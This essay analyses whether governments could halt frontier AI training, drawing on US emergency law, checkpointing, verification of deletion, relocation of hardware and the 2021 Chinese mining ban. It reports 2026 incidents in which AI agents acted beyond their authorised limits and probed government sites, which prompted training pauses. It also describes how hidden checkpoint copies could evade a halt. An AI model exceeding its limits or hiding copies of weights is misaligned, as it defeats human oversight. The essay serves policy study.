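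Critics reply that the Act exists to promote production, not prevent it. They raised this objection to President Biden's 2023 order, which used the Act to require reports on training and safety tests. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, found the objection legally dubious, but they were judging a reporting requirement, and a ban on training would stretch the Act much further. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, doubt that the Act can support even compulsory testing of new models. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that no federal agency can restrict frontier AI during development without new legislation from Congress.

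The president also has the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most American sanctions. It covers dealings in which foreigners have an interest, so it is poorly suited to stopping a purely domestic training run. It also exempts "informational materials", which may well include a model's answers. The Supreme Court made ambitious uses of the law riskier in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), when it refused to read sweeping tariff powers into it. The lead opinion cited as evidence against those powers the fact that no president had used the law for tariffs in half a century, and an order to stop training would be just as new.

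A president could try to avoid this reasoning by presenting the halt as a matter of foreign affairs. Justice Kavanaugh argued in dissent that Congress deliberately gives presidents broad discretion in that area, and Lawfare, a legal publication, describes a deeper disagreement among the justices about this. A halt agreed with China would fit that argument better than one that applied only to American companies in the United States.

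Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 is the legal power that most resembles an off switch. In a national emergency, it lets the president seize or shut down electronic "devices", which may include servers. Bullock and colleagues consider its use for overseeing AI unlikely, and Ball and Frazier expect courts to reject it as a basis for testing models. An emergency stop might be easier to justify than a testing programme, because the section does cover shutting down equipment. But a law written for the radio age is a weak legal basis for closing several of the country's most valuable data centres.

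If none of these laws fits, the president can't rely on the authority of the office alone. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without a basis in the Constitution or an act of Congress. *Trump's December 11, 2025 AI Order*, a newsletter for lawyers, explains that the Court rejected "inherent" power as a substitute. Seizing a data centre to stop a training run would be open to the same legal challenge.

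These doubts matter more the longer the halt has to last. Anthropic obeyed an order of uncertain legality, and the only known lawsuit against the order ended without a ruling. An emergency stop of a few weeks might therefore succeed even if a judge would eventually have found it unlawful, although a quick restraining order like the one the miners obtained could still defeat it. A halt of several years would certainly be challenged in court and would probably have to continue under a new administration. Bullock and colleagues conclude that existing powers could not support full oversight of frontier AI, which is less drastic than a halt.

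European law has a similar gap. The EU's AI Act requires providers to design certain systems so that they can halt "in a safe state", but Perez finds that no authority can order a running system into that state. He proposes emergency legislation that would let an agency order a stop to prevent serious and imminent harm. The order would name the activity, limit the disruption to other users and allow prompt review. It would also bind cloud providers and other firms whose cooperation the stop requires, under a plan drawn up before the system enters service. Perez is writing about systems already in use, but training on rented chips would raise the same problem, because several companies would each control part of the machinery.

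In the United States, Congress had not filled the gap by the autumn of 2026. Besides the AI Kill Switch Act and the bill by Sanders and Casar, proposals included a bipartisan draft of a federal framework for frontier AI, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, which represented Legion, the draft would require large developers to publish safety information and submit to independent verification. It would also override state laws on frontier AI safety for three years, which could prevent a state from imposing its own halt.

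### Limits on new data centres

Governments have been more willing to restrict planned data centres than running ones. In 2026 Texas paused grid approvals for new projects and New York adopted a moratorium on them. There seems to be no public record of a government ordering a running AI data centre or a training run to stop because of the model involved. OpenAI paused some of its training that year, but that was its own decision. The June order left Anthropic's data centres running, yet AFP still called it an unprecedented ban by a government on a domestic company's advanced model.

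New projects are easier to stop than running sites because nobody uses their services yet and their owners have usually spent only part of the budget. Companies with running sites may benefit from a moratorium, since it holds back competitors that have yet to build. A limit on new sites is therefore weak evidence that a government could close existing ones.

### What the state wants

The central governments that matter most for AI want the industry to grow. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to let the government test their most capable models before release, but participation is voluntary. Axios credits Sacks with keeping a licensing system out of the order, and quotes an official as saying that Trump "does not want to hurt the industry". In late September Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported, and the Associated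 Press reported his vow never to "stifle" AI.

Rivalry with China is one reason for this attitude. Gary Marcus, a researcher who often criticises the AI industry, complained that the June order had tripped up the American effort "from behind". *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, cites an analysis by the Peterson Institute for International Economics with a warning in its title that improvised American controls on models could help China. Neither government had a comparable worry about mining, and Beijing chose to accept whatever strategic disadvantage its ban brought.

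The same rivalry can make a government quicker to restrict access to a model. A state that sees an AI model as a strategic asset will want both to keep it from foreigners, as Lutnick's letter did, and to have a better one next year. The June order is therefore poor evidence about a training halt, because a government could issue many such orders while encouraging companies to train as fast as possible. Consistent with this reading, the first outsiders to regain access to Mythos 5 were American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, the users whose access the government had most reason to want.

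However, a state's wishes can change faster than its laws. Several defenders of the June order had strongly opposed AI regulation until a few weeks earlier. A serious accident could change minds in the same way, and a government that saw training as a threat to itself would give less weight to the companies' advice. China's ban shows that an industry's local allies can do little to protect it at that point. But officials who wanted to stop training would still have to consider whether China, or any other rival, was stopping too.

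### Companies that ask for limits

Some AI companies say they want the government to have more power over them. Days before Lutnick's letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay that the government should be able to block the deployment of models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky. In September he called for the industry to pace its progress, and ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's owner, Elon Musk, endorsed the idea. OpenAI had already called for mandatory national rules that month, according to Reuters. This support for regulation has no obvious equivalent among miners. A mine's owner gains when other miners have to stop, but has no reason to ask for a rule that stops everyone.

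An AI developer might want a rule that halts training across the industry because it may lose customers and staff to competitors if it stops alone. If everyone stops together, it keeps its place and avoids the cost of the next run. A common halt is most attractive to a company that is ahead, since it preserves its lead, and least attractive to one that is catching up. This may partly explain why the chief executives do not all agree. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested in September that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, ETV Bharat reported.

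Companies have already accepted some informal control. Mayer Brown reports that in late June another developer, after showing officials what its new models could do, released them first to a small group of partners at the government's request. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites reports that other leading developers have let the government approve the customers for their most advanced systems. These arrangements limit who can use a model and do not restrict training, but they suggest that relations between developers and the government are less hostile than the dispute with Anthropic implies.

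A company's support for rules in general doesn't reliably predict how it will respond to a particular order. Anthropic had publicly supported a government power to block unsafe models, but when the government blocked two of Anthropic's models, the company objected that the process was neither transparent nor fair. The pacing that Altman endorsed is also a much smaller commitment than a halt. Its first step places independent evaluators inside the companies, and OpenAI promised to match Anthropic on that step.

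The companies say they would accept a common rule with a clear legal process, but the government doesn't yet have the law for one. Lutnick's letter was quick because it went to a single company under existing powers. Commerce could send the same letter to every American developer on the same evening, but developers abroad would be free to continue, and both the companies and the president cite that competition as a reason not to stop.

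## Interruption, checkpoints and resumption

A halt that survives lobbying and court challenges still has to last, which depends partly on how easily the work can restart. Interruptibility is how easily someone can pause an activity. It is often confused with persistence, which is how much of the work done before the pause remains afterwards. Knitting is high in both, since a knitter can put a jumper down at any moment and pick it up a year later without losing a row.

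Large AI training runs break down so often that developers have had to make them able to survive interruptions. Mines can also be switched on and off at will, so the usual claim that a power cut ruins a training run but not a mine is mostly wrong about training. The two industries differ much more in what remains after a shutdown. A stopped mine leaves only its machines, while a stopped training run also leaves a file containing nearly all the work so far.

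### Why mining has no memory

Every guess at Bitcoin's puzzle has the same tiny probability *p* of success, so the chance that *n* guesses all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose a miner has already failed *m* times. The chance that the next *n* guesses fail too is

(1 − *p*)ᵐ⁺ⁿ / (1 − *p*)ᵐ = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A miner's earlier failures don't change the expected wait for the next block. A miner with 0.1% of the network's hashrate wins one block in a thousand on average, and blocks arrive about every ten minutes, so the expected wait is 10,000 minutes, or about a week. If the miner goes three weeks without winning a block, the expected further wait is still 10,000 minutes.

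An hour without power therefore costs this miner only an hour's expected income, about $1,200 at the $28.5 million a day that all miners together earned in July 2026. Mining accumulates no progress for an outage to destroy, and the machines are guessing at full speed again within minutes of the power returning.

Miners in Texas can earn money by switching off. Electricity there is sometimes very expensive, mostly on hot afternoons, and a miner who has bought power in advance at a fixed price can sell it back instead of using it. In its production update for August 2023, a month of extreme heat, Riot Platforms reported $31.7 million in power credits. About $24 million came from selling power back, and most of the rest from programmes that pay customers to be ready to reduce their demand. Riot mined 333 bitcoin that month, worth roughly $9 million, which was less than a third of the value of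 the credits.

That month was exceptional, but miners can make the same decision every day. At late November 2026 prices, an efficient mine earns about $107 from each megawatt-hour, so it should switch off whenever it could sell the power for more.

### What a checkpoint holds

Training progress accumulates, so a power loss would erase months of work if nobody had saved it. Developers therefore save checkpoints, which record the model's weights, the run's position in the training data, its place in the schedule of step sizes and the state of the random number generators. Checkpoints also record two running averages that most training software keeps for every weight and uses to decide how large the next correction should be. A run restarted from a checkpoint can continue almost as if it had never stopped.

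Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely means losing more work at each failure. Let *w* be the time needed to write a checkpoint, *τ* the interval between checkpoints and *M* the average time between failures. Writing takes up a share *w*/*τ* of the running time. A failure comes, on average, halfway through an interval and destroys *τ*/2 of work, which is a share *τ*/(2*M*) over the long run. The sum of the two is smallest when

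*τ* = √(2*wM*)

John Young, a computer scientist, published an approximation for the best interval between checkpoints in 1974. If writing a checkpoint takes one minute and failures come every three hours, the best interval is about 19 minutes. A sudden power cut would then destroy about ten minutes of work on average, and restarting would take additional time. A planned stop loses even less, because the operator can save a checkpoint first.

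*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes 54 days of a Meta training run on about 16,000 H100s. The run stopped 466 times, and 419 of those interruptions were unplanned, an average of one every 3.1 hours. Most of the unplanned interruptions came from faulty hardware. Software handled nearly all of the restarts, and engineers had to intervene substantially only three times. The run still made progress more than 90% of the time.

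Larger clusters fail more often because they have more parts. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips to train GPT-6 Astra. If those chips failed as often as Meta's did, failures would interrupt the run every half hour. If saving a checkpoint takes one minute, the best interval between checkpoints falls to about eight minutes, and an average failure destroys four minutes of work, or about $13,000 of computation at $2 per chip-hour. Leaving the same chips idle for two hours would cost $400,000, so idle time is the main cost of an interruption for a training run, as it is for a mine.

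Recovering from a building-wide blackout is harder than recovering from one broken chip. Cooling and networks have to come back before the chips do, and some equipment will probably fail when it powers up, so a restart could take hours. In reinforcement learning, the model may also be halfway through thousands of long tasks when the power goes out, and it has to start them again unless the software saves those attempts too. Neither the slow restart nor the lost tasks would damage the weights already saved to disk.

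### Data centres that cut power on request

Operators have started to use this flexibility deliberately. In May 2025, Emerald AI tested software that controlled 256 Nvidia chips in an Oracle data centre in Phoenix, Arizona. Users had labelled each job by how much delay it could tolerate. When demand on the local grid neared its peak on a hot day, the software slowed some jobs and paused others, which cut the cluster's power use by 25% for three hours while the jobs stayed within their agreed limits. Google says it cut the power used by its machine-learning work during three grid events in 2024, in a trial with Omaha's public utility, and it signed agreements with two more American utilities in 2025.

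These were partial reductions, and the Phoenix cluster was several hundred times smaller than the one that trained Astra. But the reductions required the ability to stop a job and continue it later, which Meta's run had used hundreds of times.

Price is a bigger obstacle to pausing AI training than technology. Under a contract like IREN's, which brings in $60,000 per megawatt each day, an AI data centre earns about $2,500 from each megawatt-hour. Even at $2 an hour per H100, it earns about $1,400. The wholesale price of power in Texas can't rise above $5,000 per megawatt-hour and is rarely near that, so an AI operator would gain from selling its power back for only a few hours a year, if at all. A mine can gain from switching off when the price reaches about $107. Training can stop as readily as mining, but each idle hour costs far more.

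### How resumability changes a halt

Because a run can resume, a company loses less by obeying an order to stop. If the order reached the cluster described earlier five months into its six-month run, the company would already have used about $580 million of computation, assuming 79,000 chips at $2 per chip-hour. If stopping destroyed all of that work, the company would have a strong argument for an emergency injunction and a reason to delay complying. A checkpoint preserves the work, so the company can continue the run later and loses only time.

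Officials can also act on weaker evidence when a stop lasts only a few hours, because the loss from cutting the power, which the earlier calculation compared with the probability of harm, is then small. OpenAI already does something similar internally. Its monitoring software watches training runs in which capable models use tools, and pages staff when it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule would probably be impractical if every pause wrecked the run.

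Checkpoints also make a stop easy to undo. If a judge suspends the government's order or a new administration withdraws it, the developer can load a checkpoint and resume training the same day, provided it has kept the chips and the staff. This suits a government that wants a short pause, but it is a serious weakness for one that wants the model never to exist.

A checkpoint also reduces the hardware someone would need to finish a training run in secret. After five months of a six-month run, a sixth of the computation remains. The original cluster could do that in a month, but about 13,000 chips could do it in six months, using 18 MW instead of 110 MW. This advantage fades in a long halt, as better training methods reduce the computation a new run needs. At *g* = 3, after about 20 months, a new run would need no more computation than finishing the old one.

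The file is also small enough to move quickly. A common format uses 14 bytes for each parameter, or weight. Two bytes hold the rounded value used in computation, four hold a more precise copy, and the two running averages take four each. A model with a trillion parameters therefore has a checkpoint of about 14 terabytes. A link of 100 gigabits a second, which is ordinary in a data centre, would transfer it in about 19 minutes. The rounded weights alone take up two terabytes and would transfer in less than three minutes. Someone with only the rounded weights could still continue training, because the software can rebuild the running averages, probably with a brief loss of efficiency.

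### Why nobody can prove deletion

Destroying a training run's checkpoints is the obvious way to keep it stopped, but an inspector who watches an engineer wipe a disk doesn't learn whether another disk holds the same file.

Barnett attributes the difficulty to the many copies that ordinary training creates. A run that saved a checkpoint every 19 minutes for six months would write nearly 14,000 checkpoints. The operator would overwrite most, but each save sends a very large file across the site's internal network, so an unauthorised copy could easily look like a routine save.

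Better records would help but would not rule out hidden copies of the weights. Barnett notes that even if tamper-proof logs covered the whole run, someone might extract the weights through a side channel, a physical trace of the computation such as a chip's power use. This would be hard for outsiders but much easier for the developer, which owns the building, knows the software and is the party the inspectors are checking. A thief or an employee might also have taken a copy before monitoring began.

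The problem is worst between rival states, because a government that had deleted everything could not convince the other side that it had. For a finished model that could cause a catastrophe, Barnett therefore recommends monitoring the developer's inference and continuing to watch for stolen weights, and he warns that even this may not be enough.

A national halt is easier in this respect. The government can prosecute anyone who keeps a copy, which would deter most people. It could also encrypt the official checkpoint with a key split between the company and a regulator, so that neither could resume the run alone. These measures can't rule out a hidden copy, but a state acting within its own borders may accept a low probability that one exists.

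Stopping a training run before it finishes makes any remaining copies of the model less dangerous. A finished model can do harm on a small cluster of chips, but an unfinished one may need thousands more chips for months before it is useful. The authorities therefore have some chance of preventing harm after an early halt by restricting access to chips, but after a late halt they may have to contain the file itself, which nobody yet knows how to do.

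At a mine, the authorities have only the machines to seize. Coins already earned don't help earn more, so once the ASICs are gone the owner can't resume without replacing them. But new machines can mine at full speed immediately and need nothing from the old site, which is one reason mining could return to China so quickly. A government has to control machines to keep either mining or a training run stopped, but with a training run it also has to worry about copies of the checkpoint file.

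### The pauses of 2026

Two leading developers paused some of their own training in 2026 after AI models acted outside their authorised limits. No government ordered these pauses, but they are the best available evidence of what happens when a frontier developer stops training.

OpenAI announced its first pause in August. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold for longer, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Fortune (2026) reported that other research and work on customer-facing products also continued. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figures.

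OpenAI always meant to resume its paused work on Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported on 10 August that the company was pausing some portions of the work but would eventually release the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dates the large run's restart to 28 August, when some smaller experimental runs were still on hold. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, but the delayed run was for future versions of the model, so the quick release doesn't show that the pause caused no setbacks.

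The technical restart from a checkpoint may take minutes, but a developer that has stopped for safety reasons also has to decide what is safe to restart, which took OpenAI weeks. Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI had also suspended frontier-model inference in its research clusters for jobs that could run code or reach the internet. It then reviewed each workload, letting some resume under new controls and sending others back for changes. In mid-August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting.

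The September pause was shorter and broader. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* notes that it was the company's second in three months. OpenAI stopped the affected run after an incident on 20 September. The Press Trust of India reported that the company then announced a pause in all other training, evaluation and inference with tool use for its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it restarted reinforcement learning and "internal inference" that day. The word "internal" suggests that customers kept their access during the pause.

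The public learned of the restart on 23 October, when OpenAI described it in a post called *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The Straits Times reported it the same day in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then, OpenAI had been training its most advanced models for 22 days. It had no obligation to announce the date sooner, and it may have told some officials or evaluators privately. Still, the delay illustrates how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether a known developer is training at known sites.

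Anthropic's pause was narrower. It reported in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. An environment is a simulated setting, such as a computer network or a code repository, in which the model attempts tasks. Other training could presumably continue during the pause.

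These episodes show that frontier training can stop for days or weeks and start again. If 100,000 chips had stood idle for all 11 days of the September pause, the lost computing would have been worth about $53 million at $2 per chip per hour. The true loss was probably smaller, because a developer can use idle chips for other work. In August remarks quoted by the blog thezvi, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research, which tries to make models behave as intended, and to new monitoring systems.

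By November the company was presenting such pauses as a normal management tool. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists pausing internal training among the ways it paces its work, along with holding back finished models such as GPT-6.1 Astra. All of this is the company's own account, and no outside body seems to have confirmed that the paused runs were idle.

The pauses are much weaker evidence about a government halt. OpenAI chose their scope, judged when the conditions for restarting were met, and could expect to resume within weeks. A company that has no say in when a halt ends may lose staff and customers and miss loan payments. The pauses also left OpenAI's other research running, whereas a long halt would probably have to restrict some of a company's other research.

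### Whether a paused developer catches up

Critics of pauses often object that they only store up progress for later, because chips and ideas keep accumulating while large runs are on hold, and developers use them all at once when the restriction ends. This stored potential is called an overhang. *Cruxes for overhang*, a GPT-4-era essay from the research group AI Impacts, defines it as the extent to which leading developers could quickly increase their systems' capabilities if they wanted to and were allowed to.

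An AI Impacts essay compares two simple models of how a pause affects AI progress. In one, progress follows an underlying curve, and when the pause ends the developer jumps to where it would have been without it. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate from where it stopped, so a one-year pause leaves the developer a year behind permanently. The essay places the truth somewhere between the two but doesn't estimate where.

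The size of the dispute depends on how long the pause lasts. Suppose the computation used for notable models would have kept growing about fourfold a year, and let *c* be the share of the missed growth that a developer recovers immediately. After a pause of *T* years, the developer's first new run is larger than its last by a factor of 4 to the power *cT*.

| Length of pause | No catch-up (*c* = 0) | Half (*c* = 0.5) | Full (*c* = 1) |
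|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| 6 months | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 2 years | 1 | 4 | 16 |

The two models differ by only 4% for the September pause, a difference nobody could detect in the next AI model. The pauses of 2026 therefore can't settle the argument, however quickly OpenAI released its next products. After two years the two models differ by a factor of 16, so it matters a great deal which is more accurate.

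If a halt leaves chip factories and data-centre construction alone, the stock of chips will keep growing, which would help developers catch up afterwards. Inference would keep the chips in use during the halt, and their owners could switch many of them to training as soon as the order lapsed. AI Impacts doubts that good historical analogues exist, but mining is a partial one. By January 2022 the network was running at about 190 EH/s, at or above its level before the ban, because the machines had survived and manufacturers had kept making more. The comparison is only partial because hashrate measures only hardware, and a miner learns nothing from one block that helps with the next.

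AI developers learn from each run, which is the main reason to doubt that they would fully recover from a pause. AI Impacts argues that a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better if the developer had completed one of 10²⁷ a year earlier, although it can't estimate how much better. A developer that skips the intermediate steps has to discover several generations of problems at once. Better models also speed up later progress by bringing in revenue, attracting investors and researchers, and helping to write the next model's code. A pause interrupts those gains, and more chips alone can't recover them.

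Research can continue while the largest run is on hold, which strengthens the case for catching up. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the number of experiments per OpenAI researcher hit a record high in mid-August, when the company's largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI attributes much of the change in its researchers' daily work to coding agents, which the median researcher had used only modestly at the start of the year. The record therefore fits an existing trend and doesn't show that the hold freed people to do more experiments. AI Impacts is sceptical of that kind of substitution, and asks why researchers weren't already making much faster progress on algorithms if they could have been.

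An overhang does harm only if the restriction ends abruptly or developers find a way around it. A limit might end abruptly because it expires, a condition is met, or a court strikes it down. Casar's bill would lift its pause once new safety rules were in place, so every developer might be free to resume at about the same time. AI Impacts suggests planning for what follows a ceiling, for instance by raising it gradually. Going by the table's figures, a regulator ending a two-year halt could permit runs four times as large as the last one and wait for the results before allowing runs sixteen times as large.

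People also disagree about how bad a late jump would be. If two years pass without progress and then two years' worth arrives at once, safety researchers and public agencies have little time to study the intermediate models. AI Impacts thinks that time is most useful when models are close to being very dangerous, which makes a sudden jump through that range especially harmful. A government might still accept the risk if it used the two years to build the inspections and legal powers it lacked at the start.

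## Relocation and reuse of hardware and workloads

A developer that can't resume a training run at home may try to finish it abroad. Whether that works depends on fungibility, which is how readily one thing can replace another. An activity's output is fungible when any unit is as good as any other, like litres of petrol. Its sites are fungible when operators can do the same work in many places, and the uses of its machines are fungible when owners can switch them from one job to another.

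Bitcoin mining sites are interchangeable. A coin mined in Texas is worth as much as one mined in Sichuan, and a miner needs little more than cheap power and a network link. But mining ASICs have almost no other use, so their owners can do little except move, sell or scrap them.

AI training differs from mining in its output, its sites and its hardware. Models aren't fungible the way coins are, because a thousand small models don't add up to a frontier model. But rival developers' best models can do much the same work, so a government that fears a certain level of capability gains little by stopping one developer if another reaches it. Few sites have enough well-connected chips for a frontier run, though a developer can move a run between them by copying a file. The chips also have many uses besides training.

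### Where China's mining went

George and colleagues used customs records to follow mining machines after China's ban. Their test of Chinese exports combines three comparisons: mining equipment with similar products such as scanners and keyboards, countries that already had a lot of mining with countries that didn't, and the months after May 2021 with the months before. This controls for a trade dispute that cut all Chinese exports to one country, or a rise in the Bitcoin price that increased demand for mining machines equally everywhere. Exports of mining equipment to the mining countries rose by 30% relative to the comparison groups, mainly because more went to the United States.

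American import records show a larger change. Imports of mining machines rose by 58% relative to similar products. The increase came from other countries as well as China, possibly because some Chinese machines took an indirect route. Because it peaked several months after the ban, George and colleagues think growing American demand explains it better than Chinese miners getting rid of idle machines. Most of the equipment went to states that already had mines, such as Texas and Georgia.

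Hashrate in the United States more than doubled from its level before the ban. Other established mining countries showed little change on average, though hashrate may have grown in one of them. Fred Thiel, then chief executive of the American company Marathon Digital, told The Information in June 2021 that Chinese miners were selling their machines second-hand or moving them to places like Kazakhstan.

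Thiel also said that the ban was good for his business, since the remaining miners shared the same 900 bitcoin a day. A national ban automatically raises the reward for mining elsewhere. If 38% of the hashrate disappears, each remaining miner's share rises by about 61%.

To estimate how much of the ban's effect relocation cancelled, George and colleagues put Chinese provinces and American states into one regression. Monthly electricity use fell by 1,692 GWh in each of the four Chinese mining provinces and rose by 419 GWh in each of five American mining states, so the offset was

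(5 × 419) / (4 × 1,692) ≈ 31%

The same calculation for fossil-fuel generation gives 37%. These figures depend somewhat on the method. Separate regressions for the two countries put China's total fall at 4,679 GWh a month and the American rise at 2,078 GWh, which would make the offset 44%. None of these estimates counts machines that went to countries other than the United States, such as Kazakhstan.

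The network recovered quickly. By early September 2021, the world's hashrate had risen by as much as 55% from its low in early July, according to Fortune's *That Bitcoin ‘hash crash’ that happened when China cracked down on mining?* (2021). If that low was 38% below the old level, which was the average fall for June, a 55% rise would bring the network back to 96% of its former size. The true figure was probably lower, because the July low was likely deeper than June's average. Danni Zheng, a vice president of BIT Mining, thought Chinese miners had begun switching their machines back on overseas. Miners who had covertly stayed in China also contributed to the total.

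Some of the growth abroad would have happened without a ban. Thiel said Marathon was adding 100,000 machines in the year to early 2022, each running at 100 terahashes a second. Their combined 10 EH/s is about a sixth of what China lost in June. Zheng said foreign buyers received machines over the summer that they had ordered early in the year. If such deliveries sped up after May 2021 for unrelated reasons, the increase would appear in the regressions as an effect of the ban. George and colleagues found no unusual trend before the ban, which is reassuring but can't rule this out, because machines ordered in a boom arrive months later.

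### Ethereum's switch

The end of mining on Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, provides evidence about hardware reuse. Ethereum miners mostly used graphics cards, because its designers chose a memory-intensive puzzle that gives ASICs little advantage. On 15 September 2022 Ethereum changed to proof of stake, in which a participant's chance of adding the next block depends on how many coins they have pledged as collateral. This ended Ethereum mining immediately and left miners with graphics cards that still worked.

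George and colleagues fitted one trend to the days before the switch and another to the days after, then measured the jump between them. The hashrates of Ethereum Classic, Ravencoin and Ergo, three coins that people can mine on graphics cards, made some of the largest daily gains in their histories. Bitcoin's hashrate didn't change, as one would expect if the new capacity came from graphics cards. Five coins together gained 245 terahashes per second (TH/s), and Ethereum had about 830 TH/s before the switch, so roughly 30% of the displaced computing power seems to have moved to other coins almost immediately.

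They call this figure a rough approximation, because a guess at one coin's puzzle may take more work than a guess at another's. The total also includes 60 TH/s from Litecoin and Dogecoin, which miners generally mine on ASICs, so former Ethereum miners probably didn't cause those gains. Without those gains, the share falls to 22%. Ethereum Classic, whose puzzle is very similar to Ethereum's old one, alone accounts for 17%. The calculation could also understate reuse, because it misses any cards that owners later sold to other industries.

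The estimate of the electricity saved is harder to believe. George and colleagues find that American consumption fell by 6.8 to 16.6 GWh per hour. Even the lower figure comes to about 60,000 GWh a year, far more than Paraguay or Ghana uses, yet they compare Ethereum mining worldwide to those countries. Cooler weather in mid-September may have affected the estimate despite their controls for temperature, a problem the hashrate figures don't have.

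Most of the cards did not move to other coins, probably because smaller coins such as Ravencoin paid limited rewards and each new miner reduced everyone else's share. The amount of hardware that changes use depends on demand for the alternatives, and demand for AI computing is far larger than demand for Ravencoin.

### Reading the comparison for a halt

George and colleagues expect AI hardware to be relocated less than mining hardware, but potentially redeployed more to other uses. Mining companies fear sudden regulation, so they often build farms from containers that they can move quickly. AI data centres have more fixed equipment, such as advanced cooling and fibre-optic links, which makes them harder to move in the short term, though still easier than a traditional heavy industry. But cloud companies can send AI workloads to data centres in other countries, and AI chips suit many kinds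 of work.

A data centre that switches from training to inference keeps using electricity, so it counts as leakage if the aim is to cut carbon emissions. Under a halt on dangerous training, however, the government would want the owner to make this switch, which also makes the order cheaper to obey.

Chips that switch from serving models to training them threaten a halt more than chips that switch away from training. A cluster that has only ever served a chatbot may be able to train a model next week, so the authorities have to watch every large cluster, including those that had never been used for training before the halt. Officials enforcing the ban on Bitcoin mining never had to worry that someone would convert a bank's servers into an efficient mine.

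Cloud routing also matters less for training than for inference. Each user's question is a small, separate job that any site with a copy of the model can answer. A training run normally needs thousands of chips in one place for months, so a developer can't spread it across whatever machines are free.

### Moving the racks or moving the run

The 79,000-chip cluster in the example above would fill about 10,000 servers, at eight chips each. Moving it abroad would require a building with 110 MW of power and enough cooling. A new data centre usually takes 18 to 30 months to build, so unless a suitable building is already available, the move would take too long to save the training run. Customs officers would also have a fair chance of noticing the chips, which would be worth $2.4 billion at the illustrative price of $30,000 each.

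Moving the run itself is much easier. A checkpoint takes minutes to copy, so the developer needs only a willing host with a large enough cluster. If the run has a month left, renting 79,000 chips at $2 an hour each would cost about $115 million. A frontier developer could probably afford that, although the host might have to turn away other customers.

The developer's own government could still reach its managers. An order could cover everything the company does, wherever its rented machines are, and few executives would risk prison to finish a model. Training is more likely to continue because employees leave the country with a copy of the checkpoint, a foreign state steals one, or a foreign rival is already training a similar model. The rival would undermine the halt as much as the others, even though it had relocated nothing.

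### How many hosts there are abroad

Outsiders can only roughly estimate the number of possible hosts. Epoch AI's survey covers less than half of the world's AI computing, and most of its entries are in the United States. If the world total is 20 GW, as before, and only a tenth of it is outside the United States, that leaves 2 GW. This would be enough for about 18 clusters of the example's size if all of it were in large buildings.

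Some sites of this size certainly exist, including the data centres at Horinger and Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia. An American halt that China didn't join would leave at least these two sites outside it.

Chinese developers have relied on Southeast Asia for rented American chips. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) finds that Chinese companies dominate the region's rental market. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that data centres and cloud computing in Malaysia alone attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in the first nine months of 2026. In September an Indonesian company, Zankore, signed a loan of up to $3.1 billion for Nvidia chips and cloud infrastructure, according to The Business Times' *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny*. At $30,000 per chip, the whole loan would buy about 100,000 chips. Zankore would get fewer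 in practice, but one such project could still come close to the size of the example.

Sales figures don't reliably show where the chips are. Nvidia booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, according to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, but that figure includes some of its business in Taiwan and China.

The number of possible hosts also depends on the limit the halt sets. Far more buildings could house the 1,600 chips needed for a six-month run at 10²⁵ FLOP than could house 79,000. Some possible hosts may be unwilling, though. If China halted training and the United States didn't, American data centres would have plenty of suitable clusters, but the US government is trying to stop Chinese developers from using them.

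### Training across several sites

Distributed training could let several small hosts replace a large one. In a common version, each site trains its own copy of the model on different data. The sites periodically exchange their changes, combine them into a shared model, and continue training from it.

The sites have to exchange weights infrequently because the internet is slow compared with the links inside a data centre. For a model with a trillion parameters, sending one set of rounded weights over a 100-gigabit link takes nearly three minutes, but a training step takes about a second. If the sites exchanged weights after every step, their chips would be idle more than 99% of the time. Longer gaps between exchanges waste less time, but the sites' copies of the model diverge, so the run may need more computation to reach the same result. Researchers also compress the data the sites send.

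Published runs of this kind have been small by frontier standards. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens (pieces of words), using machines on several continents. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so this run used about 6 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.6% of the limit in Casar's bill. The 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP example is about 8,000 times larger than this run. Later projects have gone further, so INTELLECT-1 does not show the technique's limit.

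Barnett says a halt would need additional monitoring or restrictions if distributed training methods became good enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model across clusters that are each small enough to escape supervision. He classifies such an advance as difficult to reverse, presumably because nobody can take back a published method. The halt he describes would therefore restrict research on both distributed training and better models.

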